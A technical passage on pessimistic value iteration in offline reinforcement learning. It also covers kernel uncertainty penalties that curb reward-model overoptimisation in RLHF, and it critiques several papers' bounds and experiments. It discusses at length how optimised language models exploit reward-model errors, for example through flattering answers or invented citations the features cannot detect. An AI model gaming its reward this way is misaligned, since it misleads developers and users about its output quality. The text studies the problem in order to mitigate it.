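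The chosen action is therefore worse than a by at most twice the error bound at a. A narrow bound at one good action is enough to guarantee a good choice, even if the data contain little about the bad actions. However, the search may miss a good action that has few readings. If the true reward at x = 3 is 1.5, the cautious choice gives up 0.5, which is within the maximum loss of 3.57 set by the guarantee.

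The conservative rule for controllers compares the same lower limit with a threshold. Pessimism only ranks actions by their lower limits, so it always returns an action, even if every limit is unacceptably low. A safety-critical system therefore still needs the threshold and a fallback.

### Pessimistic value iteration

Most actions also affect what happens later. Suppose the log contains K episodes of H steps. Each step records a state s, an action a, a reward between 0 and 1, and the next state s′. The input to the regression is the pair (s, a). Pessimistic value iteration works backwards from the last step, and at each step h it does the following:

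1. For every recorded example, compute the target y = r + V(s′), where V is the cautious value already found for the following step. After the last step, V is zero.
2. Fit kernel ridge regression to these targets, which gives μ(s, a) and σ(s, a).
3. Set Q(s, a) = μ(s, a) − βσ(s, a), cut off at zero and at H − h + 1, the most reward still obtainable.
4. In each state, choose the action with the largest Q. That largest value becomes V(s).

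Without the penalty, step 4 would select overestimated actions, and step 1 would pass their inflated values on to all earlier steps. Jin and colleagues write the penalty as (β/√λ)σ(s, a), so their β must be divided by √λ to match the β used here. The accompanying formula for their kernel version includes the subtraction in step 3, but the pseudo-code omits it, so implementing the pseudo-code as printed gives ordinary value iteration.

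If the error bound holds for all states, actions and steps, the expected total reward of the learned policy falls short of the best policy's by at most

2 · Σₕ E[ βσ(sₕ, aₕ) ],

where the expectation runs over the states and actions that the best policy would meet. The same argument works with any other policy in place of the best one, so it is enough for the data to cover one good policy. Earlier theory usually required data on every state and action. For models that are linear in known features, Jin and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can improve on this in the worst case, apart from the factor β and a constant.

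Some of the usual assumptions are easier to satisfy here than in a physical experiment. The targets lie between 0 and H, so their noise is sub-Gaussian, and whoever collected the log is allowed to have adapted to earlier results. But V itself comes from noisy data. The kernel version therefore splits the episodes into H batches, using the earliest batch for the last step and later batches for earlier steps, so that each V is fixed before the noise that enters the next regression. The pseudo-code assigns episodes to batches at random, which would no longer ensure this if the collection was adaptive.

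The norm assumption is stronger than before. The earlier bounds assumed a limit on the RKHS norm of only one function, but here a single limit must hold for the expected target under every V that the algorithm might produce.

The guarantee is also numerically loose. With ten steps and a failure probability of 1%, the theorem's condition makes β at least 53 at λ ≈ 1, even if the norm bound and the information gain were both zero. For the guaranteed loss to fall below 10, the best possible total reward, each batch would need about 11,000 readings similar to each situation that arises under the good policy, or more than 110,000 episodes in total. The theorem is better evidence about which data matter than about how much reward a particular policy will lose.

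*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Lai, Chang and Wu, 2024) applies the penalty twice when the log has rewards for only some of its episodes. The method learns the reward by kernel ridge regression, subtracts an error bound from it, uses the result to label the remaining episodes, and runs pessimistic value iteration. With finitely many features, the method's error limit has one term that shrinks only with the number of labelled episodes and another that shrinks with the number of unlabelled ones. These explicit rates require data that cover all policies under consideration, so they lose the main advantage of the original result.

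### A kernel from a reward model's last layer

Developers of language models also learn a reward first and then optimise against it. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare two responses to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to give the preferred one a higher score. They then train the language model to maximise this score minus w times its divergence from the original model. Most papers call this weight β, but this report already uses β for the scaling factor.

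Under the Bradley–Terry model, the usual model of the comparisons, people prefer response 1 to response 2 with probability 1/(1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))), where r₁ and r₂ are the true rewards. The learned reward is only an estimate of r, so strong optimisation can lead the language model to produce responses that the reward model overrates. In an experiment in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), response quality peaked after about 600 training steps and then fell.

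A penalty for this setting needs a kernel on text. A reward model turns a prompt and response into a vector e of numbers, its last-layer features, and the score is a weighted sum φᵀe. The product k(z, z′) = e(z)ᵀe(z′) is then a kernel, and the RKHS norm of a reward function is at most the length of any weight vector that produces it. Let M = λI + Σᵢ eᵢeᵢᵀ, summed over the training responses. The formula for the posterior variance becomes

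σ²(z) = λ e(z)ᵀM⁻¹e(z).

One can compute M⁻¹ once and reuse it, so the amount of computation for each new response depends on the number of features but not on the number of comparisons. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (Zhang, Ton and colleagues, 2024) uses √(eᵀM⁻¹e), which equals σ/√λ. The usual alternative is to train several reward models and measure their disagreement, which takes far more memory and computation.

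The matrix M is flawed because it counts individual responses, although people judged pairs. Suppose every training pair consists of two French responses or two English ones. The comparisons then contain no evidence about whether answering in French is better. But M counts every French response, so σ is small for French, as if the model had learned its value. The proof uses a step from regression on single responses that doesn't hold for pairs. A matrix built from the differences e₁ − e₂ within each pair would avoid the problem.

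### An early test on dialogue and summaries

Zhang and colleagues first created a setting in which they knew the true reward, using a "gold" reward model with 13 billion parameters to supply preferences in place of people. They flipped 30% of these preferences at random and trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on the result. They then optimised a language model against this second reward model for 1,500 steps, with w set to zero to provoke overoptimisation.

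With ordinary training, the learned reward kept rising while the gold reward began to fall. The last-layer uncertainty grew with the gap between the two rewards on both a dialogue and a summarisation data set. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked the gap less consistently on the summarisation data.

They also developed a less cautious penalty. Subtracting bσ/√λ from each response's reward assumes the worst weights for each response separately, although all responses share one weight vector. Their method, Adversarial Policy Optimization, instead assumes the worst single weight vector for the policy as a whole. Let g be the policy's average features minus the average features of a set of reference responses, such as answers that people had approved. The worst case within the allowed region lowers the average reward by

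b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

If we ignore the reference responses, this penalty is never larger than the average of the separate penalties, by the triangle inequality. It is sensible if only the average reward matters. But if half the responses are unfamiliar in one direction and half in the opposite direction, their features can cancel in g, and the penalty disappears even though every response is unfamiliar.

A second experiment used real human preferences and w = 0.05. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The table gives the percentage of prompts on which the first method won and lost, for 200 dialogue prompts and 100 summaries:

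| Comparison | dialogue, won / lost | summaries, won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| per-response penalty against no penalty | 33.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 30 |
| policy-wide penalty against no penalty | 31.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 18 |
| the same, with reference responses for both | 35.5 / 25.0 | 55 / 39 |
| policy-wide against per-response penalty | 36.0 / 24.5 | 67 / 30 |

The first row is the cleanest test of the kernel penalty, and its results are modest. On the dialogues, the penalty won 67 times and lost 54. Two equally good methods would produce a split at least that uneven more than a quarter of the time. The result on the summaries is stronger, because equally good methods would produce a split at least as uneven only about 3% of the time.

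On summaries, the policy-wide penalty led ordinary training by 57 percentage points, but it also received good reference responses that ordinary training did not. When ordinary training used the references too, the lead fell to 16 points, so most of the original lead is not evidence for pessimism.

The theorem behind the method does not cover these runs. It assumes an infinitely wide network and adds a constant of unspecified size to the error bound. Zhang and colleagues also tuned b instead of deriving it. They tried 1, 5, 10 and 15 for b² and kept the value that stabilised the uncertainty and gave the highest reward on validation prompts. The experiments are evidence that σ can be informative about a reward model's errors, but they do not show that the true reward lay within a known distance of the prediction.

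### Choosing among finished responses

Best-of-N selection is a simpler use of a reward model that leaves the language model unchanged. It generates N responses to a prompt and returns the one with the highest score. A larger N improves the best available response but also increases the chance of selecting one that the reward model overrates.

In *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (December 2025), Liu, Lu and Sun instead proposed selecting the response with the highest lower confidence limit. Their model multiplies the reward difference in the Bradley–Terry formula by a reliability that depends on the annotator and is negative for those who tend to prefer the worse response. They calculate uncertainty from the differences between paired responses, which avoids the flaw in M. They prove that the expected loss against the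 best candidate shrinks as 1/√n with n comparisons and depends on how well the data cover the best responses. This matches the result for pessimistic value iteration, but only when n is large, the features are known and the reward is linear in them.

For the experiment, they trained on a data set with feedback from 1,500 people, which gave 42,306 comparisons, and used 2,048 features from a pretrained model. For each of 805 prompts they generated 128 responses. A separate reward model, whose scores correlate strongly with human preferences, then rated the selected ones:

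| N | ordinary selection | pessimistic selection |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The pessimistic version scored 2 to 6 points higher at every N. Across these and three other selection rules, it scored higher in 17 of 20 comparisons, though the comparisons share prompts and responses and so are not independent. But both columns peak at N = 40 and then fall by about 50 points. If this decline comes from overoptimisation, as its shape suggests, the penalty hardly reduced it.

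The size of the penalty may be part of the reason. At 95% confidence, Liu and colleagues multiply the standard error by 1.96, which is correct for one response chosen in advance. For 128 candidates generated without using the reward model, the factor should be about 3.5. Reinforcement learning is harder to correct for because it uses the learned reward to search among all possible responses. With 2,048 features, a bound that holds for every feature vector at once needs a factor of about 46, even if the estimation errors are exactly normal. A penalty that large might leave the reward model with little influence on which responses are chosen.

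### How large the penalty should be

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, published a derivation in June 2026 that ties the penalty to the weight w. They treat the reward of a response as uncertain, with a normal distribution of mean μ and variance σ². An imagined adversary may replace this distribution with a worse one but pays w per unit of divergence. Lowering the mean by t costs wt²/(2σ²), so the adversary minimises

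μ − t + wt²/(2σ²).

The minimum is at t = σ²/w, which leaves the adjusted reward

μ − σ²/(2w).

For other distributions, the adjusted reward is −w ln E[exp(−r/w)]. Several rules that developers had used for groups of reward models are special cases of this expression. A very large w gives the group's average score, and a w close to zero gives its lowest score. When the rewards are normally distributed, the expression subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average, which is another common rule.

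The formula has one fewer tuning parameter only because Hahami and colleagues set the weight on staying close to the original model equal to the penalty on the adversary "for simplicity", though these are different quantities. The pessimism comes from the adversary, not from the uncertainty itself. In the same paper, a Bayesian calculation without an adversary gives μ + σ²/(2w), which rewards uncertainty.

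The adjusted reward is not a lower confidence limit, so it cannot support a safety claim that needs a fixed failure probability. With w = 0.05, the penalty σ²/(2w) equals 3σ only when σ = 0.3. At σ = 1 the penalty is 10, while 3σ is 3. At σ = 0.05 it is 0.025, and the true reward lies below the adjusted one 31% of the time even if the normal distribution is correct. The formula's derivation also depends on a well-calibrated σ, and the paper contains no experiments that test it.

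### Where the guarantee fails to carry over

The guarantee of pessimistic value iteration requires an error bound that holds for every input. For language-model rewards, such a bound is hard to obtain mainly because of the labels and the features.

People's preferences can differ systematically from quality, which is a more serious problem than the yes-or-no form of the labels, because the random error in a preference is bounded. If annotators favour long or flattering answers, the reward model learns that tendency as part of f. More comparisons then reduce σ without reducing the error, as with a biased sensor. The annotator model of Liu and colleagues can identify people who choose less reliably than others, but not a bias that everyone shares.

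Experiments with a gold reward model cannot reveal such a bias either, because the same model produces the labels and scores the results. The labels are therefore correct on average, apart from the random flips.

The formula for σ treats the features as fixed, but training usually adjusts them to the same comparisons that determine the weights. Using features from a frozen pretrained model avoids this, but the true reward may not be a weighted sum of those features, in which case no finite B exists. Even if one exists, nobody has a reliable value of B for human preferences. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) warns that applying results for linear models to arbitrary deep-network features can create misleading confidence.

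A last-layer kernel also lacks the squared-exponential kernel's most useful property, which is that σ returns to its maximum far from the data. The last-layer kernel's σ measures only whether the data cover a response's feature vector. If the features do not distinguish a real citation from an invented one in the same format, a response with invented citations has the same σ as one with real citations, however rare invented citations were in training.

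Optimisation makes this worse because it trains the policy to produce responses with a high penalised reward. The penalty steers the policy away from unfamiliar feature vectors, so the reward errors it can still exploit are those that cannot be detected from the features. σ may therefore correlate less with the reward error when the penalty is part of the objective than it does under ordinary training.

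Other measures of uncertainty also have weaknesses. The reward model of Sun and colleagues outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each response. Its uncertainty score is the average overlap between this distribution and those of other responses. In their tests, the score was higher for mathematics, law and foreign languages than for ordinary chat, while two ensemble methods showed little difference. But the overlap also shrinks when a response's predicted reward is far above the others, so a response that the model greatly overrates can count as certain. With standard deviations of 1, the overlap falls from 1 to 0.14 as the difference between the means grows from 0 to 4.

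In training, the penalty of Sun and colleagues raised peak quality and delayed the decline that followed, but did not prevent it. Developers who use such a penalty still have to decide when to stop training, and the penalised reward is a poor guide because the policy has been trained to maximise it. They need fresh judgements of the policy's current responses, preferably from people or tests not involved in training the reward model.
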